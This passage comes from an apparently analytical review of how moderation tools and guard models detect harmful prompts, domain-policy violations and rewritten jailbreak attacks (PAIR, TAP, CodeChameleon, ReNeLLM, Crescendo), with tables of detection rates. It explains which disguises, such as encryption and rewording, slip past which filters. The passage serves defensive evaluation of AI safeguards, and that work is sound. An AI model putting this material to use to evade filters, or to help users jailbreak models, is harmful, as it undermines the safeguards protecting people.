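| OpenAI API, manipulation | 38% | 32% |
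| OpenAI API, integrity | 47% | 40% |

The results fit this explanation quite well. The general models flagged far more of the answers than of the prompts, perhaps because a question about self-harm can come from a person who needs help, whereas instructions for self-harm are dangerous whoever asked for them. Llama Guard 4 follows the same pattern on self-harm. On manipulation and integrity, however, Llama Guard 4 did not flag many more answers than prompts, and OpenAI's API flagged fewer. This suggests that neither tool covers the subject. Privacy is an exception for OpenAI's API, which flagged more of the answers there, but an answer that explains how to install spyware may count as illicit advice even if the tool has no privacy category.

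In this comparison, the researchers told the model that wrote the answers to make them as harmful as possible, so some answers may be much worse than what a user would normally receive. They also checked only 20 answers per category by hand.

A model that detects few harmful prompts as a filter may still refuse to answer them. Mariaccia and colleagues compared how models classified prompts with how they responded when given the same prompts directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, either answering a request it classified as harmful or refusing one it classified as benign. Mistral Large and Grok-2 were inconsistent on more than half. Claude Haiku's 38% detection rate on self-harm therefore reflects only how it classified prompts under one short instruction, and its refusal rate could be much higher or lower.

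The last likely cause is a shortage of training examples. A guard model may have a category on its list but recognise only the most familiar ways of asking for it. This is hard to confirm without knowing what the developer trained the model on. Nearly every tool in the benchmark did well on prompts from public collections and worse on new prompts about the same subjects, which is an indirect sign of such a shortage.

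### How the choice of requests moves a score

All 24 tools detected more of the prompts from existing datasets than of those Waibl and colleagues wrote. The difference was negligible for gpt-oss-20b, but for some other tools it was larger than the gap between a good tool and a poor one.

| Tool | Written for the benchmark | From existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 97.9% |
| Ministral 3B | 89.7% | 92.3% |
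| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 98.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 84.8% | 98.6% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 80.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.9% | 69.2% |

The tools' detection rates and ranking depend on which prompts are tested. Llama Guard 4 catches four in five plain harmful prompts from the existing datasets but about one in two of the new ones. PolyGuard-Qwen, another guard model, has the highest rate on the existing datasets, while Ministral 3B ranks second on the new prompts and twelfth on the existing ones.

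The two sets have slightly different mixes of categories because the researchers chose not to write prompts about harm to minors and took 30 from existing datasets instead. This can't account for much of the gap. Even if Llama Guard 4 had flagged all 30, its rate on the other 390 prompts from existing datasets would still be 79%.

Two explanations remain, and both could be true. Developers may have trained their tools on the public datasets or on very similar text, which would make the old prompts unusually easy. The new prompts may also be harder, because their writers aimed for variety and may have chosen subtler requests. The Claude models' large gaps make the second explanation more plausible, since nobody trained these models specifically as filters for these collections. However, general models may also have seen public datasets during training.

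In either case, when two studies report different detection rates for the same tool, the choice of requests alone could account for a difference of 20 or 30 points. Similarly, if plain and rewritten prompts came from different requests, the rewriting could seem to hide harmful content when the underlying requests were just harder to detect.

### Tests against written policies

The harm categories so far come from benchmarks, but an operator usually wants to know whether a tool enforces the rules that apply to its own business. A bank may need to block requests for help with insider trading, and an employer may need to block discriminatory hiring advice, though neither is a standard category in a general moderation tool.

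In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built an early test from the uses prohibited by Meta's Llama 2 policy and OpenAI's usage policy. They grouped these uses into 11 categories and collected 30 harmful instructions for each. They based the test on the policies because, as far as they knew, earlier evaluations did not cover all the prohibited uses consistently. They were studying how further training affects a model's refusals, not how well filters work.

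In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to moderation tools on a much larger scale. (Their benchmark is separate from the guard model PolyGuard.) They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education, human resources and social media, and used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. For each rule, they had language models with weak safety training write examples that break it, then produce safe versions on the same topic. The benchmark contains over 100,000 examples, roughly half of them safe.

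They tested 19 tools. The following table gives detection rates for six of them, using the results for messaging platforms to represent social media.

| Tool | Social media | Finance | Law | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% | 86% | 74% | 84% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 64% | 65% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 66% | 23% | 29% | 76% |
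| OpenAI API, newer model | 15% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| OpenAI API, older model | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.4% |

The tools miss a much larger share of prompts that break the rules of specialised domains than of prompts in general categories. OpenAI's newer model flagged 90% of the cyber prompts in the previous benchmark but only 47% of the cybersecurity examples in this one. It flagged practically none of the code generation examples, which break rules against things like insecure programming patterns and biased implementations. Again, some of these count as misses only under the domain's own policy. Insecure code is largely outside the scope of a general moderation API, so a company that needs to prevent it can't rely on one.

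Some of the higher detection rates are less impressive than they look. Kang and colleagues report the F1 score along with the detection rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. Rearranging the formula recovers the precision:

precision = (F1 × detection rate) / (2 × detection rate − F1)

On law, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 score of 56.6% and a detection rate of 65.8%, which together imply a precision of about 50%. If half the examples are safe, it also flagged about two-thirds of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished legal misconduct from legitimate legal questions. WildGuard detected slightly fewer harmful prompts in the same domain (63.8%), but its F1 score of 76.4% implies a precision of about 95% and, under the same assumption, a false-positive rate of about 3%.

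On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, a tool that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67%. Only four of the 19 tools beat this in law, and none did in code generation. A tool that flags everything isn't useful despite its fairly high F1, but these results indicate that most tools are far from being able to enforce the rules of those domains.

Most of the errors were failures to detect harmful text. In the social media domain, the tools had an average precision of 70% and an average detection rate of 48%. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate or learned preference for letting harmful text through over blocking harmless text. Commercial incentives could produce such a preference, since customers notice when a filter blocks a harmless request but may never learn that it missed a harmful one. Context seems to help, since in code generation and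 cybersecurity, nearly all the tools with usable scores did better on full conversations than on isolated statements or instructions, by an average of more than five points of F1.

There are reasons to treat the exact rates with caution. Language models extracted the rules and wrote the examples, and an example can violate a rule's wording without being harmful in the view of a professional in that field. The safe versions were also meant to be difficult to classify. Most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, so the results may not apply to rules from elsewhere.

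### What developers have added

Developers of early moderation systems concentrated on abusive and explicit language, the main problem in website comments. A polite request for help with fraud contains no such language. The older OpenAI model in the table detected none of the examples in finance, law or code generation and 0.4% of those in cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced the broad illicit category with the newer model, which detected 47% of the cybersecurity examples but only 9% of those in finance. Its detection rate in code generation stayed near zero.

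Llama Guard's coverage has broadened over several versions. Kang and colleagues compared four versions on examples based on Instagram's rules, which is a fair test because Meta owns Instagram and develops Llama Guard. Between the first and fourth versions, the average F1 across 23 categories rose from 29% to 61%. F1 rose from 5% to 69% on misinformation and from 47% to 80% on cybersecurity.

The broader coverage didn't improve detection in every category. On hate speech, F1 peaked at 78% in the third version and fell to 73% in the fourth, while the results for harassment were uneven. Training the model on new categories may have made it worse at detecting old ones, though other differences between the versions could also explain the results.

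Listing hate speech as a category also doesn't guarantee that a tool will detect it reliably. Llama Guard 4's F1 of 73% on Instagram's rules shows that it can recognise hate speech, but it flagged only 42% of the hate speech prompts that Waibl and colleagues used. F1 and the share of prompts flagged are different measures, but the results suggest that the tool recognises some forms of hate speech much better than others. The category list shows operators which subjects the developer intended to cover, but they still have to test how well the tool covers them.

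### Tools that accept a custom policy

Some tools let operators supply their own rules, which should solve the problem of missing categories. With a general model, the operator writes the rules into the model's instructions. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 to judge answers in their experiments. They gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the harmful instruction, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and asked it to rate the violation from 1 to 5.

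Waibl and colleagues tested whether this kind of guidance improves detection by giving four general models three versions of the instruction. In the short version, they only asked whether the prompt was harmful. The long version described the task of a content moderation system and mentioned general usage policies, but listed no categories. The third version added the benchmark's 11 categories to the long one. The table shows the share of all 1,400 prompts, harmful and benign, that each model classified correctly.

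| Model | Short | Long | Long with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Adding the categories to the long instruction helped GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hurt Mistral Large 3. The effect was surprisingly weak, given that the list matched the test exactly. Switching from the short to the long wording mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained ten points, so its rate in the main results understates what it can do, while GPT-5.2 lost almost eight. GPT-5.2's false-positive rate was close to zero with all three instructions, so nearly all its errors were misses. The accuracy figures imply that its detection rate fell from about 92% with the short version to about 82% with the long one, then recovered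 to about 87% when the researchers added the categories.

Waibl and colleagues suggest that a longer instruction may lead a model to look for innocent interpretations of less explicit requests, but they didn't test this. They ran each version only once, so small differences between the columns may be noise. The larger differences are a good reason for operators to test an instruction on their own model before adopting it, because the same wording can make one model stricter and another more lenient.

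The experiment probably understates the value of a custom policy in specialised domains. Any general model already treats malware, self-harm instructions and hate speech as harmful, so a policy listing those subjects adds little information. A rule about what a financial adviser may tell a client is less obvious, so writing it down could make a much larger difference. It could also make the model flag more legitimate financial questions, which an operator would discover only by testing benign prompts from that domain.

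Developers can also build a guard model to apply rules supplied with the text. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to do this, and it detected 89.0% of the plain harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' main test with no false positives. That is a good result on ordinary subjects, but it doesn't show how closely the model would follow an unusual policy, such as one that permits something most tools prohibit.

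Anthropic's constitutional classifiers use written rules during training. According to Mariaccia and colleagues, the developer writes a "constitution" that defines harmful and harmless content, has a language model generate examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples. To cover a new category, the developer adds rules and generates more examples. This addresses two causes of missed categories, since the new rule comes with examples, but it requires retraining, whereas an operator can edit the instruction to a general model in minutes. Outside researchers have also had less opportunity to check the classifiers' results by category. Mariaccia and colleagues could not include them in their benchmark because Anthropic had not made them available for public testing.

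## How much does detection change when a model rewrites the prompt?

Rewriting a harmful request can leave a tool's detection rate almost unchanged or cut it by more than half. The effect depends mainly on how much of the original request stays readable and on which tool checks it. The best evidence comes from Xin and colleagues, who tested the same requests on the same filters in plain form and after ten kinds of jailbreak attack.

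### The same requests, plain and rewritten

Xin and colleagues used the 417 plain harmful prompts described earlier, each of which has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, to attack seven models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used ten attacks. Eight of them are AdvPrompter, DeepInception, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, DrAttack, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. The ninth, Adaptive Attack, puts the request in a fixed template and searches for an ending that makes the model more likely to comply. The tenth, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves to the harmful one over several turns.

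The six filters are OpenAI's moderation API, Llama Guard, the first version of Prompt Guard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3. InjecGuard is a small classifier for detecting prompt injection, meaning instructions slipped into a model's input to override its original task. Its developers trained it to raise fewer false alarms than similar tools. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. The researchers used it as a filter by asking it whether each text described harmful behaviour.

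All seven target systems date from 2023 or 2024, and Meta has since released newer versions of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. It is also not entirely clear which versions the researchers tested, because they describe the original Llama Guard but link to Llama Guard 3, and the instruction they gave to o3 appears under the heading "O1".

The table gives input detection rates for prompts written against one open target, Vicuna-7B, and one commercial target, GPT-4o. The rows are ordered from the prompts OpenAI's API flagged most often to those it flagged least. A dash means there is no result for that target.

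| Form of the request | OpenAI API, Vicuna-7B | OpenAI API, GPT-4o | Llama Guard, Vicuna-7B | Llama Guard, GPT-4o | o3, Vicuna-7B | o3, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77% | 77% | 96% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Crescendo | – | 76% | – | 95% | – | 98% |
| AdvPrompter | 73% | – | 93% | – | 98% | – |
| DeepInception | 73% | 73% | 87% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| TAP | 64% | 64% | 84% | 63% | 98% | 97% |
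| PAIR | 61% | 48% | 82% | 38% | 92% | 94% |
| AutoDAN | 50% | – | 76% | – | 99% | – |
| DrAttack | 49% | 48% | 59% | 66% | 97% | 96% |
| ReNeLLM | 41% | 29% | 86% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| CodeChameleon | 2% | 10% | 35% | 39% | 97% | 97% |

With 417 requests, a rate near 75% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so chance could explain the small drops at the top of the table but not the large ones.

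### How much of the request is left

AdvPrompter leaves the original request in place, and detection of its prompts fell by only four points for OpenAI's API, three for Llama Guard and one for o3. Detection by these three filters also fell only slightly with DeepInception. DeepInception's template doesn't adapt to the target model, so OpenAI's API flagged 73% of the prompts regardless of the target.

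CodeChameleon encrypts the request and supplies a function for decoding it, so none of the original wording is left for a filter to recognise. OpenAI's API went from flagging about three-quarters of the requests to almost none, and Llama Guard flagged less than half as many as before. Only o3 held up, flagging 97%. It may have decoded the requests or treated the encryption itself as suspicious.

For OpenAI's API, the order of the table is close to what one would predict from the methods alone. Adding text reduces detection a little, rewording reduces it more, and encryption eliminates nearly all of it. Llama Guard fits this pattern less well because it still flagged 86% to 90% of the ReNeLLM prompts, on which the API did badly. ReNeLLM's changes, which include paraphrasing, reordering, misspelling and partial translation, alter the words more than the meaning, so a guard model that can process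 several languages and misspelled text could plausibly still recognize the request. Llama Guard did much worse on DrAttack, which splits the meaning across several individually harmless fragments.

GradSafe's detection rate fell the most. It flagged 98% of the plain requests and 94% of the AdvPrompter prompts written against Vicuna-7B, but only 15% of the DeepInception prompts, 1% to 3% of the ReNeLLM prompts against most targets and none of the CodeChameleon prompts. A prompt that asks the target to continue a story or complete code doesn't produce the gradient pattern that GradSafe detects, even when the harmful request is still in the text.

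Rewriting can also raise detection. OpenAI's API flagged every Adaptive Attack prompt written against Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 77% of the plain requests. The API did not flag about a quarter of the requests in plain form, so something in the template or the added ending must have triggered the flag when they were rewritten.

The Crescendo result is harder to trust. Its detection rates are within a point of those for plain prompts on all three filters in the table, which is surprising for a method designed to avoid asking for harmful content outright. Xin and colleagues conclude that the final conversation remains easy to detect despite its gradual build-up. However, they used a community implementation, whose last turns may state the aim more openly than the original method would.

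### The same attack on different targets

PAIR is the best attack for comparing targets because it ran on all seven. It also had the widest spread of detection rates for Llama Guard.

| Target model | Attack success rate | OpenAI API | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 73% | 87% | 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 61% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61% | 77% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 59% | 75% | 89% |
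| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 57% | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | – | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 48% | 38% | 94% |

Among the five open target models, Llama Guard's detection rate is lower where PAIR's attack success rate is lower. This is probably because PAIR stops rewriting as soon as its judge reports a success, so more resistant targets get more heavily disguised prompts. The two GPT models don't fully fit this explanation, since PAIR succeeded against them more often than against the Llama models, yet its prompts for them were harder to detect. Perhaps the GPT models reject crudely disguised prompts but accept well-disguised ones.

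TAP, which works in a similar way, shows a smaller spread. Llama Guard flagged between 63% (GPT-4o) and 87% (Mistral-7B) of its prompts, depending on the target, while OpenAI's API flagged 60% to 71% and o3 flagged at least 96%. Detection varied least for AdvPrompter, with Llama Guard flagging 92% to 95% of the prompts written against four open models. For ReNeLLM, OpenAI's API flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts for four targets but 86% of those for Qwen2.5-7B. GradSafe flagged 98% of the Qwen prompts and 3% or less of the others, so the Qwen result may well be a mistake.

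If harder targets force heavier rewriting, then prompts collected from weak open models make filters look more effective than they would be at protecting a current commercial model. None of the target models here is recent enough to test this.

Some of the paper's numbers can't be right. It reports that OpenAI's API flagged 57% of the PAIR prompts against GPT-4 Turbo at the input and let 50% pass both checks, but at most 43% could have passed. Prompt Guard's impossible 29% pass rate on PAIR prompts, mentioned earlier, also raises the average pass rate for PAIR against GPT-4o across all six filters to 38%. With the highest pass rate possible given the share Prompt Guard flagged at the input, the average would be about 33%.

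The 48% that OpenAI's API scored on PAIR prompts against GPT-4o may be a mistake. The API's input, output and pass rates for PAIR and DrAttack are identical on that target, and the two attacks also match each other on Qwen2.5-7B, so one set of results may have been accidentally copied over the other. Llama Guard's 38% is safer to rely on because it isn't duplicated in this way.

### Were the rewritten prompts still harmful?

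A fall in the detection rate shows that a tool does worse on the rewritten prompts only if those prompts still ask for something harmful. Xin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers, but they don't report a similar check of the prompts.

The paper reproduces three PAIR attempts against GPT-4o in which both the prompt and the response passed OpenAI's moderation API. None is clear evidence that rewriting hid a request the API would otherwise have caught. Two ask for conspiracy articles, one claiming that the attacks of September 2001 were a hoax and the other linking 5G to COVID-19. The API has no category for misinformation, so it might have missed the plain versions too. The third asks for a drink recipe with a code word in place of a banned ingredient, and GPT-4o answered with what appears to be an ordinary cocktail.

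For Llama Guard, however, the published rates show that some of the fall in detection is real. The judge labelled 54% of GPT-4o's answers to PAIR prompts harmful, and the prompts that drew those answers presumably kept their harmful aim. Llama Guard flagged 38% of all the PAIR prompts, so even if every prompt it flagged was a successful one, it caught at most 38/54, or 70%, of the successful prompts. It missed only 4% of the 417 plain requests, so even if all those misses were in the successful group, it flagged at least 50/54, or 93%, of the same requests before they were rewritten. Rewriting therefore lowered its detection rate by at least 22 percentage points on requests that the judge considered successfully jailbroken.

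The same calculation doesn't work for OpenAI's API. It flagged 48% of the PAIR prompts, which could include up to 89% of the successful ones. That is higher than the 77% of plain requests it flagged, so the apparent fall from 77% to 48% could partly reflect prompts that had become harmless. The evidence against the API is much stronger on CodeChameleon, where it flagged 10% of the prompts and 71% drew a harmful answer from GPT-4o, so it flagged at most one in seven of the successful prompts.

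An attacker can measure how well a reworded prompt keeps its meaning while hiding the harm. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) score both properties in 114,000 jailbreak prompts made by combining 125 simple harmful prompts with 912 rewording strategies.

### Checking the answer as well

An output filter can catch attacks that the input filter missed. Comparing the prompts that a tool missed with the attempts that it missed at both input and output shows how much the output filter adds. The figures below are for attacks on GPT-4o.

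| Attack | Attack success rate | OpenAI API: missed prompt | OpenAI API: missed both | Llama Guard: missed prompt | Llama Guard: missed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 54% | 52% | 50% | 62% | 48% |
| TAP | 41% | 36% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM | 76% | 71% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| CodeChameleon | 71% | 90% | 41% | 61% | 13% |

Checking the target model's answer helps most against CodeChameleon, because the model has to decode the request to answer it and then replies in ordinary text. Llama Guard missed 61% of the prompts but caught about four in five of those attempts when it checked the answers. Checking answers also helped with ReNeLLM.

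Against PAIR and TAP, the output check added almost nothing for OpenAI's API and a modest amount for Llama Guard. Refusals, which give the filter nothing to flag, explain only part of this. The judge labelled 54% of the PAIR answers harmful, while OpenAI's API flagged 12% and Llama Guard 25%, so the API caught at most 22% of the harmful answers and Llama Guard at most 46%.

PAIR's prompts often ask for harmful material as journalism, fiction or a hypothetical case, and the answer tends to keep that framing. This disguise therefore carries over from the prompt to the answer, unlike encryption. Yet in some published examples, OpenAI's API missed the PAIR prompt but caught the answer. One such answer was a supposedly educational account of human trafficking written from the traffickers' point of view.

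o3 flagged 69% of GPT-4o's answers to PAIR prompts, more than the judge rated harmful. At least 15% of these answers were therefore flagged by o3 but not rated harmful by the judge. Either o3 is too strict or the judge was too lenient, and the study doesn't show which.

A moderation tool can flag the answers to two similar attacks at very different rates. PAIR and TAP both succeeded in at least 94% of attempts on Mistral-7B, but OpenAI's API flagged 78% of the answers to PAIR prompts and only 34% of the answers to TAP prompts. Llama Guard's rates were much closer, at 76% and 69%.

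Xin and colleagues also report results for successful attacks alone, with Mistral-7B as the target. For several attacks, this restriction changes the detection rate little because almost every attempt succeeded. OpenAI's API flagged 71% of all TAP prompts, and since 98% of those prompts succeeded, it must have flagged between 70% and 72% of the successful ones. Similarly, Llama Guard flagged 67% of all AutoDAN prompts and between 66% and 68% of the successful ones. A target that resisted more of the attacks would better test whether successful prompts are detected at a different rate.

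### Does some filter catch every attack?

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly all the jailbreak techniques they tested, and that earlier work may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. They point mainly to Prompt Guard and o3, which flag most attacks at the input and usually bring the pass rate below 5%.

Prompt Guard has to be left out of this argument because, in the configuration tested, it also flagged nearly every benign prompt. Its near-perfect rates on jailbreaks therefore don't show that it can distinguish them from benign prompts. InjecGuard's results should also be read with caution. It caught all the CodeChameleon prompts against most targets but only about 46% of the plain harmful requests, which suggests that it was responding to the form of the attack.

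The remaining detector, o3, performed well, flagging more than 90% of the prompts for most combinations of attack and target. Even on PAIR, the attack it handled worst, its pass rate never exceeded 9%. It flagged far fewer prompts for some combinations, including only 23% of AutoDAN prompts against Mistral-7B. In that case it then flagged 86% of the answers, and 5% of the attempts passed both checks.

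o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the benign prompts, compared with 6% for Llama Guard and 5% for OpenAI's API. Those prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. They were also all plain requests, with none written in jailbreak form, so the 14% doesn't measure how often o3 would flag an innocent role-play or coding task that resembles an attack.

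Speed and cost also count against o3. It took about seven seconds and one US cent to check each attempt, prompt and answer together, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. At that price, screening 100,000 exchanges a day would cost nearly $1,000. Xin and colleagues recommend o3 for high-stakes use and auditing, and prefer the two cheaper tools for routine screening. But those two tools let through roughly half of the PAIR attempts on GPT-4o, so the optimistic conclusion about detection doesn't apply to the setup they recommend for routine screening.

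A result that holds for "at least one" filter also depends on choosing that filter in hindsight. A researcher can look up which filter did best on each attack, but an operator has to choose before knowing what will arrive. The operator could instead run all the filters and block anything that any of them flags, but the false positives would then accumulate too. Without Prompt Guard, the five false-positive rates are 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 14%. A combined filter would wrongly flag at least 14% of the benign prompts, if the filters' mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and up to 43% if they never overlapped.

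This evidence suggests that one slow and fairly strict general model detected almost every attack, while the cheap tools many operators use missed a large share of the better-disguised ones.

### A newer test of OpenAI's API and Llama Guard 4

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested OpenAI's moderation API and Llama Guard 4 on ten sets of jailbreak prompts. They had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing these tools with their own defence, but they ran the rival tools with default settings and released their code. The test also isn't fully independent of the earlier one, because both teams are based at the CISPA research centre in Germany and share an author.

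The researchers used more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts and three target models with weak safety training: ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some prompts are the same for every target, including AIM and DevMode (role-play templates that users shared online), prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, and two sets that encode or otherwise obscure the request. Others come from programs that adapt to the target, such as GPTFuzz, which produces variations on hand-written jailbreaks.

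The table shows the share of attempts that each system flagged in either the prompt or the answer. Ranges cover the different targets.

| Attack | OpenAI API | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 encoding | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Combined obfuscation | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| TAP | 36–39% | 49–56% | 78–91% |
| PAIR | 40–54% | 49–67% | 70–77% |
| DevMode | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| GCG | 46–51% | 62–76% | 81–94% |
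| WildJailbreak | 49% | 54% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 72–73% | 100% |
| AIM | 55% | 49% | 100% |
| GPTFuzz | 61–64% | 75–86% | 100% |

OpenAI's API again detected nothing once the request was encoded, even though this time it was also given the answer. Llama Guard 4 flagged almost all of these prompts, whereas the older Llama Guard had flagged fewer than half of the CodeChameleon prompts against most targets. The encodings are different, so this isn't a clean comparison of versions. It also isn't clear that Llama Guard 4 decodes the text, since it could have learned that encoded requests are usually attacks.

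TAP and PAIR were among the hardest attacks for all three systems to detect. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker model's reasoning between versions, which varies the wording much more than a template does. AutoDAN's prompts look different from each other but repeat the same role-play instruction. However, Llama Guard 4 did no better on AIM, a fixed template that has been public for years, so varied wording doesn't fully explain why prompts go undetected.

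The study reports no results for the same requests in plain form, so it can't show how much the rewriting changed detection. For example, OpenAI's API caught only about half of the GCG attempts, even though GCG leaves the original request in the prompt. Either the added string interfered with the classifier or the API would have missed many of the plain requests too, and the results can't show which.

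The closest baseline is a test by Waibl and colleagues, in which OpenAI's API flagged 74% of plain harmful prompts and Llama Guard 4 flagged 70%. Chang and colleagues found rates of 33% to 40% for the API and 68% to 69% for Llama Guard 4 when the tools checked prompts without the answers. The API's drop is larger than a different set of requests would usually produce, since it still flagged 62% of the harder prompts that Waibl and colleagues wrote themselves. Llama Guard 4's overall rate barely drops, but near-perfect results on the two obscured sets raise its average. On the other eight sets, with ChatGLM3-6B as the target, its simple average is 63%, even with the answers included.

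Both studies ran PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN against Vicuna-7B and checked the results with OpenAI's API, so their rates should be similar.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Flagged by OpenAI API: Xin and colleagues | Flagged by OpenAI API: Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 63% | 49% |
| TAP | 66% | 39% |
| AutoDAN | 62% | 51% |

The newer rates are 11 to 27 points lower. As with plain prompts, the choice of requests could explain much of this gap, though differences in how the two teams set up the attacks could also contribute.

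The two studies disagree even more about Prompt Guard. Xin and colleagues found that it flagged every benign prompt, while Chang and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a detection rate between 53% and 59%. Both papers link to the same version of the tool, which has two attack labels, "injection" and "jailbreak". Xin and colleagues added the two labels' probabilities together before applying a threshold. If the tool gives the injection label to ordinary instructions, this method would flag nearly everything a user types. That may be what happened, but Chang and colleagues don't explain how they handled the labels. The studies also used different benign prompts. Chang and colleagues used 1,000 safe instructions generated by a model, including 100 in role-play form. On these, the false-positive rate was 2.2% for OpenAI's API and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

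GuardrailAgent uses a general model, GPT-4.1 mini, with three collections of reference material: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and answers from successful jailbreaks. The system first compares a new prompt with the known ones and flags it if the match is close. Otherwise, it checks the prompt against the strategies. A separate agent compares the target model's answer with the stored answers. When the input check misses an attack that the output check catches, the system adds the prompt to the known jailbreak prompts.

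The detector flagged 93% to 94% of all attempts, with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Its developers had filled its collections from widely used public jailbreak datasets before the test, so it may have caught some attempts because it had stored very similar prompts. That would explain its perfect scores on AIM, DevMode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, whose prompts resemble one another. The detection rate fell to between 70% and 91% on PAIR and TAP, whose prompts have fewer similarities to match.

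Chang and colleagues also measured detection on only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from ChatGLM3-6B, a test the older study could run only on an easy target. OpenAI's API missed 56% of these prompts and Llama Guard 4 missed 41%. Compared with their results on all attempts, the API did slightly better and Llama Guard 4 did about eight points worse. Removing the failed attempts also changes the mix of attacks, so neither difference necessarily means that successful prompts are better or worse disguised.

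The evaluator judged every answer to the missed prompts unsafe, so an output filter should have flagged them all. OpenAI's API flagged 3% of these answers and Llama Guard 4 flagged 14%. AutoDefense, which uses several cooperating language models and checks only answers, flagged 47% of all the unsafe answers in the group.

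## Do the rates hold for prompts the tools have not seen?

Moderation tools usually detect a smaller share of prompts from unfamiliar sources. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57 percentage points on newly written prompts. Novelty probably explains only part of that fall, since the same tool dropped about seven points on Waibl and colleagues' new prompts, which were plainly harmful.

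### Training and testing on the same collections

Developers need many labelled examples to train a guard model, and public collections are the easiest to get. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), for example, describes a small guard model trained on a mixture of moderation datasets, translations and synthetic attacks. Some collections supply both training and test prompts. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces the guard model Roblox Guard, uses WildGuardTest, the test part of one such collection. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* largely follows the test settings that WildGuard's developers chose, so different guard models are often tested on the same benchmarks.

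When a guard model is trained on one part of a collection and tested on the other, it may never have seen the exact test prompts, but the same people or models usually wrote both parts using the same instructions and definition of harm. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has learned that collection, but weaker evidence that it will detect prompts from elsewhere.

How developers report results can also make a tool look better than it is. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's F1 scores range from 69% to 100% across seven English prompt benchmarks. The Qwen Team's average of 90% uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark, but an operator has to choose a mode in advance.

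*GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a prompt injection detector, had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. The drop probably has less to do with memorisation than with the type of prompt, because the 200 prompts are plain requests, which an injection detector isn't built to flag. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the same detector flagged 74% of the jailbreak prompts but none of the plain harmful requests.

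### Leaving out a whole collection

A better test leaves an entire dataset out of the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, leaving out each dataset in turn and testing on it. The classifiers are small and take a language model's internal activations as input. The paper also runs the ordinary test, which holds back some prompts from every dataset.

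AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. For classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 99.6% in the ordinary test to 91.2% in the stricter one. Across four language models, it fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

The classifiers could often label a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from, because most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 97% of the time. Copied attacks don't explain the difference, since the only exact duplicates across datasets were benign prompts.

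Detection rates also varied widely depending on which dataset was left out of training. The rate was 91% for AdvBench and 43% for HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. These were experimental classifiers, so the drop in detection may be larger or smaller for the guard models that operators install.

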